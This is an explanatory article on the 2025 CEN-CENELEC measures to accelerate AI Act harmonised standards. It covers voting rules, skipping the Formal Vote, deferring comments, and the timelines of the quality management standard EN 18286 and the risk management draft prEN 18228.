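# The 2025 CEN-CENELEC decision to fast-track AI Act standards

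## How European AI Act standards are made and why they were late

In October 2025 two of Europe's official standards bodies, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC), adopted exceptional measures to speed up the standards that support the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Their Technical Boards, which oversee the standards programme, decided that a draft with a positive vote at its public enquiry could be published without a second vote. They also asked for a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The measures were meant to make the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

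### What standards do for the AI Act

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Many of its most detailed duties apply to providers of high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Others are high-risk because of how they are used in areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education, law enforcement and migration.

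Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for the systems themselves. Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system, which means identifying risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, acting to reduce them, and repeating the process throughout the AI system's life. Article 17 covers the provider's organisation and requires a quality management system, with written procedures for matters such as design control, testing, data management and monitoring after sale. These duties are broad. For example, the provider must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, but the Act does not specify what level is acceptable.

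Harmonised standards supply that kind of detail. They are European standards that one of the official bodies writes at the European Commission's request in support of an EU law. Following one is voluntary, but under Article 40, once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a high-risk system that conforms to it has a presumption of conformity. This means authorities must presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission's question-and-answer page, *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, describes this as moving the burden of proof to public authorities, who would have to disprove conformity. Without a cited standard to rely on, a company has to defend its own reading of Article 9.

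As a fallback, Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt common specifications, which are its own technical rules and carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. It can do so if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss its deadline, or deliver something that departs from the request or deals inadequately with fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard in the Official Journal or likely to appear there within a reasonable time. A long enough delay can therefore allow the Commission to write the rules instead of CEN and CENELEC.

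### The request and the committee

The Commission issued its first formal request for AI standards, M/593, on 22 May 2023 (iTeh, *M/593*), when the AI Act was still a proposal. On 23 June 2025 it issued a second request, M/613, to match the final law. CEN and CENELEC call M/613 an amendment, but legally it repealed and replaced the first decision. The ten subject areas stayed the same: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (European Commission, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request*, 2025).

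Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, is responsible for the standards. It has five working groups. Working Group 2 (WG2), "Operational aspects", drafts the quality management standard (EN 18286), the risk management standard (prEN 18228) and a framework for conformity assessment. Other groups handle datasets and bias, cybersecurity, and the "trustworthiness" requirements such as human oversight.

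### From draft to Official Journal

CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026) sets out the ordinary procedure. A working group writes the first drafts. Its members are experts appointed by national standards bodies but serving in a personal capacity, along with experts from organisations with observer status. When the convenor and the group agree that the text has enough support, it goes to the technical committee. There, each country's single delegation must present a national view that takes account of all the interests affected.

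The committee's chair tries for unanimity first and settles for consensus if necessary. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, a guidance page on voting, defines consensus as general agreement in which no important part of the interests concerned maintains "sustained opposition to substantial issues". The definition also requires the people running the process to try to accommodate all views and reconcile conflicting arguments. Unlike unanimity, consensus allows some negative votes. The chair judges whether an objection is sustained and whether it is substantial. If doubt remains, the committee can decide by a majority of its national members, and it must record any sustained opposition.

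The draft, now labelled prEN, then goes to the national members of CEN and CENELEC for the Enquiry, which lasts 12 weeks, or 16 if a member asks for more time before it starts. The national members vote on the draft, and people and organisations in a member country can comment through their national standards body without belonging to it.

The committee then decides what to do about each comment. It can delegate this to the working group, but it remains responsible and has to approve the results. It may also hold a second Enquiry. If the second Enquiry shows that consensus is out of reach, the committee cannot hold a third and should either drop the project or consider publishing the text as a different kind of document.

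The revised text, now labelled FprEN, goes to an 8-week Formal Vote that cannot be extended. Members cannot attach conditions to their votes and must give reasons if they vote against. Afterwards, editors may correct obvious slips, and the Technical Board can allow limited technical changes in exceptional cases to prevent a defective standard. All other comments wait for the next review.

Under CEN's guidance, a member that approved the draft at Enquiry should approve it again at the Formal Vote unless later changes have altered its technical sense or the consultant who checks it for the Commission has assessed it negatively. A member that voted against the draft at Enquiry may do so again if the committee rejected its technical comments or if other members' comments have transformed the text. In practice, members are voting on how the committee handled the Enquiry comments. The rules already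 let a committee skip the Formal Vote in some circumstances.

If the vote is positive and nobody appeals, the Technical Board notes the approval and the document becomes a European standard, or EN. National bodies must adopt it unchanged, normally within six months, and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The two voting periods add up to 20 weeks, not counting time for handling comments.

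A standard published by CEN and CENELEC creates a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal. The Commission first assesses whether the standard fulfils the request and satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, and cites it only if the assessment is favourable. To support this assessment, Annex Z of each standard matches its clauses to articles of the Act. The Commission also arranges earlier checks, known as HAS assessments, of whether a draft meets the conditions for citation. The December edition of the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that Commission officials had confirmed at a JTC 21 meeting in November 2025 that they would carry out these checks on every requested standard before its Enquiry.

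### Who votes, and how many votes it takes

Only the national members vote at the Enquiry and the Formal Vote, so companies, regulators and campaigners have to persuade their national body. The European organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and environmental interests can send experts and join the discussions, but they cannot vote. People in the field call them "Annex III organisations", after Annex III of the EU's standardisation law, Regulation 1025/2012, not Annex III of the AI Act.

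CEN and CENELEC use different thresholds for approving a European standard:

| Body | Share of votes cast | Second condition |
|---|---|---|
| CEN | At least 55% in favour | The countries in favour hold at least 65% of the population of all countries voting |
| CENELEC | Simple majority in favour | At least 71% of weighted votes in favour |

Neither body counts abstentions. If 30 members vote, a draft needs 17 votes in favour in CEN and 16 in CENELEC. The second condition gives large countries considerable power to block drafts. Countries with more than 35% of the voting population can block a draft in CEN, as can members with more than 29% of the weighted votes in CENELEC.

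When the Commission has requested a standard, officials count the votes twice, once for all members and once for the "Blue-type" members only, broadly the national bodies of EU and European Economic Area countries. CEN's *Voting policy* traces this double count to an EU regulation of 2022. The standard passes if the Blue-type count is positive, even when the full count is negative. If only the full count is positive, the result is "pending". The committee and then the Technical Board look for agreement, and if they find none, the Blue-type members decide by weighted vote. A draft that fails both counts does not proceed.

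JTC 21 has no voting thresholds of its own. Each of its projects is led by CEN or CENELEC, and the lead body's rules govern the votes. The lead depends on the allocation of the committee's secretariat, though the committee can switch it for a particular project by simple majority. An outsider can't tell from the secretariat which body leads the AI Act drafts, because Danish Standards, which runs it, is a member of both. CEN-CENELEC's announcement of the October decision doesn't name the lead either. The double count applies to the drafts in any case, because the Commission requested them all. These rules are from the January 2026 edition, which removed some special provisions for joint committees from the clause on requested work, so the rules in force in October 2025 were slightly different.

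### Why the work fell behind

The standards were originally due in April 2025, according to *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the European Union, 2025), a set of slides that the JTC 21 secretariat prepared for national officials. In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC warned the Commission of significant delays. The target moved to August 2025, but in April 2025 the two bodies told Euronews that the work would extend into 2026, as Kroet reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*.

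The Commission's second request, two months later, still set a deadline of 31 August 2025, only ten weeks after the date of the request. The secretariat's slides give August 2026, but the legal text is the better authority. It gives 2025 for both the standards and the final report on them, although the request remains valid until 28 February 2027.

The high-risk duties were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. In September 2025 the secretariat expected to deliver the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, and the October measures targeted the fourth quarter. So even if the acceleration had succeeded, the duties would probably have applied before providers had a full set of standards, let alone standards that the Commission had assessed and cited.

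The secretariat attributed the delay to the technical complexity of standards that are the first of their kind, the time needed to reach consensus, and the large number of experts who were new to drafting standards. Commission officials at the November 2025 meeting blamed mainly a shortage of technical expertise. These explanations can both be right. JTC 21 had many participants, with about 200 people from 22 European countries registered for that meeting, plus observers from Japan and Canada, but ETUC reported the following month that the datasets standard still needed more contributions. Meanwhile, the cybersecurity group was rewriting its draft after the Commission found that the draft did not yet meet the conditions for a harmonised standard.

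The timing of the Commission's requests probably added to the delay. The drafters began work while the law was still under negotiation, then waited almost eleven months after it entered into force for a request that matched the final text. They also could not simply adopt international standards, because the request rules these out unless they are compatible with the Act's purpose and approach. ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard for AI management systems, did not qualify as the quality management standard because the Commission considers its goals and definitions out of line with the Act's requirements. Nobody has published an estimate of how much delay any of these causes added.

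### The new dates for high-risk systems

On 19 November 2025, about five weeks after the Technical Boards' decision, the Commission proposed changing the deadline for the high-risk duties. Under its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, providers would have had to comply with these duties only once harmonised standards and other support tools were available.

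Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates. The final law, European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The high-risk duties now apply from:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, a postponement of 16 months;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law, a postponement of 12 months.

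The recitals give the late standards as a reason for the change, along with delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment. Common specifications, the Article 41 fallback for missing standards, were also late.

The new law also bears on the uncertainty over whether a quality management standard can create a presumption of conformity. Article 40(1) attaches the presumption to the section of the Act that contains Articles 9 to 15, but Article 17, which covers quality management, is in the next section. Legislators left that wording unchanged but added a paragraph on future standards for joint compliance with the AI Act and product law. That paragraph refers to a presumption of conformity with both sections, so legislators evidently expect a quality management standard to be able to create the presumption, even if Article 40(1) does not clearly provide for it.

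Because of the postponement, standards delivered under the October measures in the fourth quarter of 2026 would arrive 11 to 14 months before the first group of duties applies. The Commission would also have to assess and cite them within that period.

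## The October 2025 decision and publication without a formal vote

At a joint meeting on 14–16 October 2025, the Technical Boards agreed to direct publication after a positive Enquiry and to the small drafting group. CEN and CENELEC announced both measures on 23 October. They called the step "exceptional and temporary" but gave no end date. The small group's drafts would still go to the working groups for comment and to a public Enquiry.

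Neither body seems to have published the decision itself. Technical Board decisions normally have a number, such as BT 48/2014, which CEN guidance cites on correcting errors in a standard before publication. Neither the announcement nor ETUC's summary in its November newsletter includes a number for the October decision. Without the text, it is unclear who chooses direct publication for each draft. ETUC wrote that the Boards were "allowing" it, which suggests that the committee still has a choice. CEN-CENELEC wrote of cases where the Enquiry result is positive and the Formal Vote is "therefore skipped", which suggests that publication follows automatically.

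### The rule that already existed

Technical committees could skip the Formal Vote long before the AI decision. Clause 11.2.2 of CEN-CENELEC's internal regulations lets a committee go directly to publication if the Enquiry vote was positive and the committee accepted no changes to the technical content. That wording comes from the January 2026 edition. When the Boards met in October 2025, the January 2025 edition, *Internal Regulations* (2025), was in force. The same rule almost certainly applied then, because the foreword to the 2026 edition lists the essential changes from the 2025 one and clause 11.2.2 isn't among them.

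The Enquiry procedure of CEN shows how a skip normally works:

1. The committee deals with every comment in the usual way, including comments from countries that voted yes.
2. If the committee has accepted no technical changes, its chair and secretary can recommend skipping the Formal Vote.
3. The committee decides by simple majority in a four-week consultation. It may not skip the vote while a negative HAS assessment remains unresolved.
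4. CEN publishes the Enquiry draft with editorial corrections only.

For standards that the Commission has requested, CEN also advises the committee not to skip the formal vote if the draft passes among all members but fails among the Blue-type members.

The ordinary rule is reasonable because, if the committee changed nothing of substance after the Enquiry, a formal vote would mean members voting on the same text twice.

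### Comments wait for the next version

The October decision changed how JTC 21 handles Enquiry comments. CEN-CENELEC said that if a draft skips the Formal Vote, JTC 21 will address the comments in the next version of the standard, which it will begin preparing immediately after publication.

This is a bigger change than the loss of the ballot. Under the ordinary rule, the committee works through the comments to find out whether the draft needs technical changes. Under the October measure, it can publish first and work through them later. A comment that the committee would have accepted, leading to a revised text and a Formal Vote, now has to wait until after publication.

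The Boards may also have used deferral to reconcile the measure with clause 11.2.2, since a committee that defers every technical comment has, strictly speaking, accepted no technical changes. Or they may have made an explicit exception to the clause. The published summaries are consistent with either reading.

Deferral also changes what a yes vote means. In November 2017 guidance, CEN advised members with technical comments to vote yes at Enquiry only if they would accept the draft even if the committee did not adopt their comments, because the committee might skip the Formal Vote. A country that ignored this advice usually took little risk, since it could vote yes to show general support, submit its comments, and still vote against the final text if it disliked the committee's changes.

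Countries now have to take the advice literally when they vote on the AI standards. A country that likes most of a draft but thinks one clause is seriously wrong can vote yes and accept the clause until the standard is revised, or vote no to a standard it wants. It can't vote yes on condition that the clause changes, because CEN requires unconditional votes. Some countries might therefore vote no where they would once have voted yes with comments. If enough of them did, the committee would lose more time than it saves by skipping the formal vote. The Boards announced the measure before the first of the requested drafts, on quality management, went to Enquiry, so no country had to learn of the new terms partway through a ballot.

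### An invented vote

Suppose 28 members vote on a draft under CEN's rules, 20 for and 8 against. These figures are invented. All 28 are Blue-type members, so the two counts give the same result, and the countries in favour hold 68% of the population of the countries voting. The draft has 71% of the votes, against a threshold of 55%, and clears the 65% population threshold by three points. It passes. (CENELEC requires 71% of weighted votes, so the same 20 countries might not be enough there.)

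One of the 20 has commented that the clause on testing does not cover AI systems that continue to learn after they are sold. The experts in the working group agree that this omission is a mistake.

With a Formal Vote, the committee accepts the comment, rewrites the clause and sends the new text to members, who can see the correction before they vote and can object to it. If one country with 4% of the voting population decides that the new clause is worse and switches its vote to no, support falls to 64% of the population and the draft fails.

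Under the ordinary skip rule, the committee can avoid a Formal Vote only if it rejects this comment and every other one that requires a technical change. It would have to record its decision to reject a correction that its own experts support, and a majority of the committee would then have to agree to publish. The mistake could still end up in the standard, but only if the committee had considered it and decided to leave it in.

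Under the October measure, the standard is published with the old clause even though the experts agree on the correction. The correction goes on the list for the next version. The committee might get around this by asking the Technical Board to approve the new testing clause as an exceptional correction before publication, but such exceptions could not replace the normal handling of a long list of comments.

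### How much time the measure saves

The Formal Vote stage takes 18 weeks in the schedule in CEN-CENELEC's *Webinar for Standard Drafters* (2026), with five weeks for editing, five for translation and eight for the ballot. Skipping the vote does not save all of that time, because editors still have to prepare the Enquiry text for publication and check it in the official languages. But the 18 weeks do not include the time a working group needs to resolve comments and write the final text, or the second HAS assessment that a harmonised standard undergoes before its Formal Vote. CEN-CENELEC warned drafters that these assessments can add to delays.

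The effect depends on how late a draft is. In December 2025, ETUC reported that JTC 21 expected its draft on accuracy and robustness to go to Enquiry on 11 February 2026. A 12-week Enquiry would then end on 6 May. Adding 18 weeks for the Formal Vote stage gives 9 September, which would leave about 16 weeks in 2026 for resolving comments and any further assessment. The ordinary procedure could just about have met the target of the fourth quarter of 2026 for this draft, but not for one that reached Enquiry in the summer.

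### Publishing known defects

Without a formal vote, JTC 21 could publish a standard containing errors that reviewers had already found. If the Commission then cited the standard, a provider that followed a defective clause would have a presumption of conformity with the requirements that clause covered. According to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a briefing by the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the October measures could undermine consensus.

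CEN-CENELEC stressed that the Enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders. Under CEN's procedure, three organisations representing consumers, environmental groups and trade unions (ANEC, ECOS and ETUC) also have the right to submit a formal opinion on a draft. This consultation helps people find defects but does little to get them fixed before publication, unless they are serious enough to make countries vote against the draft.

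The promise of a prompt revision is more relevant, because committees normally have up to five years before they must review a standard, so an immediate start is a real commitment. But CEN-CENELEC did not say when the revision would be finished, and even an amendment goes through the same stages as a new standard. On the schedule CEN-CENELEC presented in May 2026, the Enquiry stage takes 25 weeks and the Formal Vote stage takes 18, for a total of 43 weeks.

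CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process* sets out a general reform of the procedure, whose shorter periods would reduce this to about 30 weeks if editing still takes five weeks at each stage. If JTC 21 published a standard on 1 December 2026 and had a corrected draft ready the same day, the revision could complete both votes by the end of June 2027. That would leave five months for drafting, resolving comments, and the Commission's assessment and citation of the new edition before the first high-risk duties apply on 2 December 2027. It could be done, but providers preparing for the deadline would probably have to start with the uncorrected edition.

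The European Commission's assessment is the best safeguard, because a standard creates no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it. In September 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked how the Commission oversees AI standards. The Commission replied that its own staff would assess them instead of outside consultants. About a dozen officials had already reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, and the Commission took this as confirmation that it had the expertise.

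But the Commission also said that it cannot interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard meets the legal requirements. It should therefore catch a clause that falls short of Article 9, but it might have no grounds to reject a clumsy definition or a second-rate test method that experts had already offered to improve. Refusing to cite a standard prevents the legal harm, but JTC 21 then has to revise the text and the time saved is lost. After citation, Parliament or a member state can still formally object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

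### Other steps to speed up the work

The October package followed several milder measures. In slides that the Council of the European Union circulated in September 2025, the JTC 21 secretariat said it and the two standards bodies had shortened administrative processing and found more resources. It also asked national bodies to submit high-quality comments that reflected a national consensus.

On 30 September, two weeks before the main decision, the Technical Board stopped registering new projects that were not directly linked to the Commission's request. ETUC reported that the Board recognised market demand for some of these projects but wanted the requested standards to get through Enquiry first. In practice, a working group must resolve the Enquiry comments before starting new projects. It is unclear how this condition applies under the October measure if a group defers its comments to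 the next version. The freeze could end at publication or continue until the group has resolved them.

JTC 21 then presented a new delivery calendar at its plenary in Copenhagen on 18–21 November 2025. The calendar set strict time limits for resolving comments, although ETUC noted that the committee would keep updating the dates. Working groups collect some of these comments on their own drafts before the Enquiry, so the limits matter even for a standard that later skips the Formal Vote. Commission officials at the meeting supported the Technical Boards' decisions.

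The same officials' promise to carry out HAS assessments before each Enquiry suits direct publication. In CEN's ordinary procedure, the assessor receives the draft while national bodies are preparing for the Enquiry, and members get the assessment along with the text they are to vote on. By then, drafters can no longer correct that text before the vote. An AI draft may now become the published standard without further technical changes, so an earlier assessment gives drafters a chance to fix legal problems while they still can. It also moves some of the work, and potentially some of the delay, to before the Enquiry.

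The risk management draft took this route. Working Group 2 finished it in December and sent it to the Commission before the Enquiry, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The quality management draft was already out for Enquiry when the Copenhagen meeting took place.

### Direct publication for all European standards

CEN and CENELEC are now changing the procedure for European standards in general. The first changes, planned for the fourth quarter of 2026, cut the Formal Vote from eight weeks to four, move translation from before the vote to during it, and allow an Enquiry to start with only the English text. From the first quarter of 2027, direct publication is to become the default after a positive Enquiry. CEN-CENELEC attributes the reform to the need for faster standards in all fields and doesn't connect it to the AI decision.

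The general rule has stronger safeguards than the AI measure in one important respect. It requires the committee to consider all the comments first, and it brings back the Formal Vote if the committee agrees to any technical change.

| | Existing rule | October 2025 AI measure | General reform from Q1 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiry comments | The committee decides on each before publication | They wait for the next version | The committee must consider all of them before publication |
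| Technical changes the committee wants | Formal Vote on the revised text | They wait for the next version | Formal Vote on the revised text |
| Decision to skip the vote | The committee decides; in CEN, by simple majority | Not made public | Default, unless the committee chooses otherwise within six weeks |

The reform is weaker than the existing rule on the last point. Currently, a committee has to decide to skip the Formal Vote. From 2027, the CEN-CENELEC management centre will publish the standard if the committee does not respond within six weeks of a positive Enquiry. Six weeks is not long for a committee with hundreds of comments to consider, and a lack of response is poor evidence that it has considered them. CEN-CENELEC's description of the reform does not explain how the management centre will check whether it has.

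The shorter Formal Vote also weakens the case for skipping it. If editing still takes five weeks, the stage will take nine weeks instead of 18, so skipping it would save an AI standard only half as much time as under the 2025 rules.

The reform applies to drafts that enter the relevant stage after each set of changes takes effect, with no stated exception for AI. The latest AI Act drafts could therefore come under both the general rule and the October measure. If the general rule prevails, JTC 21 will have to consider the comments on those drafts before publication, and hold a Formal Vote if it agrees to technical changes.

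## What happened to the quality management and risk management standards

CEN and CENELEC published the quality management standard in July 2026, before the fourth-quarter target set in October 2025. They almost certainly held a Formal Vote on it, even though the October 2025 decision allowed them to skip that step. The risk management draft is further behind. It did not reach its Enquiry until May 2026, and skipping the later Formal Vote could not have prevented the delays before then.

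### What EN 18286 requires

EN 18286 turns Article 17 of the AI Act into a management system that an auditor can check. In *EN 18286*, a webinar for the UK's national standards body BSI, Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) describe the standard as having two layers. The organisational layer covers management responsibility, planning, staff competence, documents and periodic review, most of which a company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 will have in place. The other layer follows each AI system from design to retirement and covers testing, data management, suppliers, later changes, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. It resembles ISO 13485, the quality standard for medical devices.

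CEN and CENELEC's Enquiry draft, *prEN 18286* (2025), uses the word "quality" in an unusual sense. It defines quality as a set of characteristics "that fulfils regulatory requirements", and a note says that this means compliance with the AI Act. ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, also counts customers' expectations. Under the draft's definition, a recruitment system that employers find slow and awkward can still have quality if it meets the Act's requirements, including those on human oversight.

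Those rules protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety, so the people an AI system affects matter as much as the people who buy it. The draft suggests ways to check that controls on fundamental rights risks work, including consulting affected groups, testing in real conditions and asking independent experts to review the system.

The definition also limits who can usefully adopt the standard. Article 17 binds only providers of high-risk systems, so other providers have less to comply with. Naderi and colleagues estimate that these other providers could apply about 47% of the clauses as written and another 37% with some reinterpretation. The remaining 16% or so, including the clauses on regulatory strategy and monitoring after sale, have no content without the high-risk duties.

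### Did EN 18286 skip the Formal Vote?

Work on prEN 18286 began in October 2024, according to adamleonsmith's newsletter article *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. ETUC reported that Working Group 2 unanimously agreed on the text on 14 October 2025, the day the Technical Boards' October meeting began. The Enquiry ran for 12 weeks, from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026.

If the Enquiry vote was positive, CEN and CENELEC could have published the draft without another vote, but they seem to have held a formal vote as well. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence*, lists the standard's stage as "Closure of Vote - Formal Approval", dated 11 June 2026, 20 weeks after the Enquiry closed.

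The later dates also fit a Formal Vote. CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) dates the approval to June, while Digital Policy Alert, an online database of digital regulation, gives 12 July. Both can be right because, according to CEN's guidance page *Formal Vote*, officials circulate the result one business day after the ballot closes, and if it is positive, the text counts as ratified exactly one month after they circulate it. A ballot that closed on Thursday 11 June would have produced a result on Friday 12 June and ratification on 12 July. That was a Sunday, so the date probably comes from this formula rather than from a meeting.

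The text also changed after the Enquiry. The Enquiry draft's scope covered organisations that provide AI systems, without singling out high-risk ones. The scope in the catalogue now adds that the standard is primarily for organisations placing high-risk systems on the market or putting them into service. Naderi and colleagues mention a note in the FprEN (the version that goes to a Formal Vote) that supports reading "provider" as the provider of a high-risk system, but the Enquiry draft's definition of "provider" has no such note. Their slides also refer to clauses 8.8, 8.9 and 9.7, which are not in the Enquiry draft.

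Some of these changes may only reorganise the text, but changing whom a standard is for seems to be a technical change, which requires a Formal Vote under the ordinary rule. CEN and CENELEC do not seem to have directly confirmed the vote in any public statement, but the catalogue stage, the ratification date and the revised text all suggest that one took place.

### What is still unknown about the vote

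CEN sends Enquiry results and comments to its members and the committee. Neither the result for this draft nor the number of comments seems to be public. The result was probably positive. Working Group 2 had been unanimous, and a second Enquiry would have taken 12 of the 20 weeks before the Formal Vote closed, leaving little time for anything else.

If so, direct publication was available, but the committee did not use it. That would mean a positive Enquiry allows direct publication but does not make it automatic, a point the two summaries of the October decision left unclear.

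The committee's reasons are not public either. The simplest explanation is that it wanted to make the changes described above before publication. It also had less reason to hurry after November 2025, when the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties. Some experts had objected to the October measures, and according to ETUC, the chair of JTC 21 prepared an implementation plan to address their concerns. The plan may have favoured an ordinary vote where time allowed.

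The committee worked quickly. If members had the usual eight weeks to vote, as described in CENELEC's *Formal Vote*, the ballot opened on 16 April, 12 weeks after the Enquiry closed. The usual ten weeks for editing and translation would have left two weeks to resolve all the comments, so the editors and translators probably worked faster than usual or started before the experts had finished.

### Publication and citation

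BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) announced the British edition on 23 July 2026, eleven days after ratification. BSI wrote that the standard provides a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. This was premature because the Commission had not yet cited the standard, as Naderi and colleagues had correctly told their audience on 21 July.

According to Digital Policy Alert, the citation took effect on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 in the Official Journal. The date was exactly a year after Working Group 2 agreed on the draft, and more than 13 months before the first high-risk duties apply. The Commission can cite a standard with restrictions that exclude some of its clauses, so a provider relying on the citation would need to read both the decision and the standard.

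### What direct publication would have saved

BSI announced its edition six weeks after the Formal Vote closed. If CEN had started preparing the Enquiry draft for publication on 22 January and needed the same six weeks, the standard could have come out in early March 2026. Another five weeks for translation would move that to early April. Skipping the vote would therefore have saved 15 to 20 weeks.

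Those weeks looked valuable in early 2026 but mattered much less once legislators had postponed the high-risk duties.

The published standard would have been worse. It would have lacked the clarification about high-risk systems until the next version, and it would have sent readers to the wrong place for help with fundamental rights. The October 2025 draft refers them to Annex F of the risk management draft, which was still in preparation. When that draft went to Enquiry in May 2026, it had no Annex F, and its guidance on fundamental rights was in Annex C. An editor can easily correct such a reference, but only once the other document is stable.

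### The risk process in prEN 18228

The risk management draft applies product safety methods to AI. It treats risk as a combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, and it covers harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. Damage to property or the environment counts when it can affect people in one of those ways. The draft does not cover a company's own business risks.

The Enquiry text, in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, sets out a process that continues for as long as the AI system exists:

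1. The provider adopts a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, sets criteria under that policy and writes a risk management plan.
2. It describes the system's intended purpose and the misuse it can reasonably foresee, identifies hazards, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm each could cause.
3. It compares each risk with its criteria.
4. It reduces risks by working through a hierarchy of control measures, verifies that they work and evaluates the risk that remains.
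5. It judges whether the overall remaining risk is acceptable, reviews the whole process, and then collects information after sale and acts on it.

An invented example is a system that ranks job applicants. The hazard is that its training data contains few people who have taken career breaks, so it tends to rank them too low. A recruiter who reads only the top 20 applications exposes people with career breaks to this hazard, and the harm is that they lose a fair chance at the job. The provider estimates how often this harm would occur and how serious it would be, and finds that the risk exceeds its criteria. It then improves the data, tests the system again and decides whether the remaining difference in ranking is acceptable. If recruiters later start using the ranking to reject people automatically, monitoring after sale should reveal this, and the provider has to reassess the risk.

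The draft requires the provider to set "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but does not specify how large a remaining difference is acceptable. One clause covers the process for setting and updating the criteria, an annex covers the evidence behind them, and part of another annex covers criteria for interference with fundamental rights. The provider must also take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art.

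This approach makes sense because the same document has to cover medical software, exam grading and border control, and a single limit would make little sense for all of them. But, like the Act itself, it leaves companies without guidance where they most need it, so two providers could both follow the process and accept different amounts of discrimination. In his article on the quality management draft, adamleonsmith wrote that such a standard may not leave arbitrary decisions to the provider. Whether prEN 18228 avoids leaving such decisions to the provider depends on how strictly auditors and authorities interpret "objective".

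### More than 400 requests to reconsider

According to the catalogue, the draft risk management standard was due to go to Enquiry on 12 February 2025, but Working Group 2 was still arguing about the text in the autumn. Experts had submitted reconsideration requests, which ask the group to reopen points in the draft. By ETUC's November newsletter, the group had dealt with the requests on the definitions and on the general requirements for a risk management system, but was still working through those on the risk management process itself. In December, ETUC put the total number of requests at more than 400 and reported that the group was also reviewing the annexes. The target for finishing the draft was mid-December.

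The group was also still clarifying which organisations the standard applied to. An older description, still in the catalogue in Slovenian, covers organisations and individuals that provide AI, use it or are affected by it, as well as effects on organisations, the market and society. The Enquiry draft is for organisations that provide AI systems. That fits Article 9, which puts the duty on providers, but changing the intended users so late meant checking requirements throughout the text.

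To save time, Working Group 2 had already set aside contributions for a risk catalogue, planning to return to them in 2026 as a separate project. The Enquiry draft still has an annex with examples of hazards and the harms they can cause, but the annex is informative, meaning it adds no requirements. A fuller catalogue would have been particularly useful to small companies with no experience of assessing risks to fundamental rights. The Technical Board's freeze on new projects may delay the catalogue further if the Board does not consider it part of the Commission's request.

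Removing the catalogue made the draft easier to finish. Leaving it for later was sensible, because Article 9 requires a risk process and providers can follow one without an official list of hazards. Still, postponing the catalogue had reduced what the standard offered well before anyone considered skipping its Formal Vote.

### From December to the Enquiry

Working Group 2 finished the draft in December 2025, meeting or nearly meeting its target. In late 2025, CEN and CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* said the draft was expected to follow the quality management standard to Enquiry "soon". The Enquiry opened on 7 May 2026, more than four months after the group finished and almost 15 months after the catalogue's due date.

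It is not public how long the Commission's check before the Enquiry took or whether it led to changes. Ordinary preparation also takes time, but the quality management draft went to Enquiry just 16 days after Working Group 2 agreed on it. That was before the Commission promised to check every draft first. The new check may therefore have used up much of the time that skipping a Formal Vote would save.

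A 12-week Enquiry would have ended on 30 July. National bodies closed their own consultations earlier to prepare their votes. SFS (2026), the Finnish standards body, took comments until 9 July, and SIS (2026), the Swedish one, until 1 July.

DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists a public comment period from 11 September to 11 November 2026. It applies to a German and English edition that replaces DIN's withdrawn English-only edition of the same May draft, so it is not a second Enquiry. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) similarly lists a bilingual edition of the quality management draft, published on 20 February 2026 and open for comment until 20 April, although the Enquiry on that draft had ended in January.

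These late consultations matter more if a standard skips its Formal Vote. If there is a Formal Vote, comments on the German text can still influence how Germany votes on the final draft. If the standard is published directly, German readers who waited for a translation would be commenting on a text that Germany had already voted on.

The result of the Enquiry on prEN 18228 does not seem to be public, and there is no sign that CEN has published the standard directly. The catalogue forecasts publication on 30 March 2027, but its forecasts are not very reliable. It gave 2 December 2026 as the due date for the vote on EN 18286, but that vote closed almost six months earlier.

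### Where the time went

| Step | EN 18286, quality management | prEN 18228, risk management |
|---|---|---|
| Working Group 2 finishes the draft | 14 October 2025 | December 2025 |
| Enquiry opens | 30 October 2025 | 7 May 2026 |
| Enquiry closes | 22 January 2026 | 30 July 2026, if it lasted 12 weeks |
| Formal Vote closes | 11 June 2026 | No public date |
| Publication | July 2026 | Forecast for 30 March 2027 |
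| Citation takes effect | 14 October 2026 | Not yet possible |

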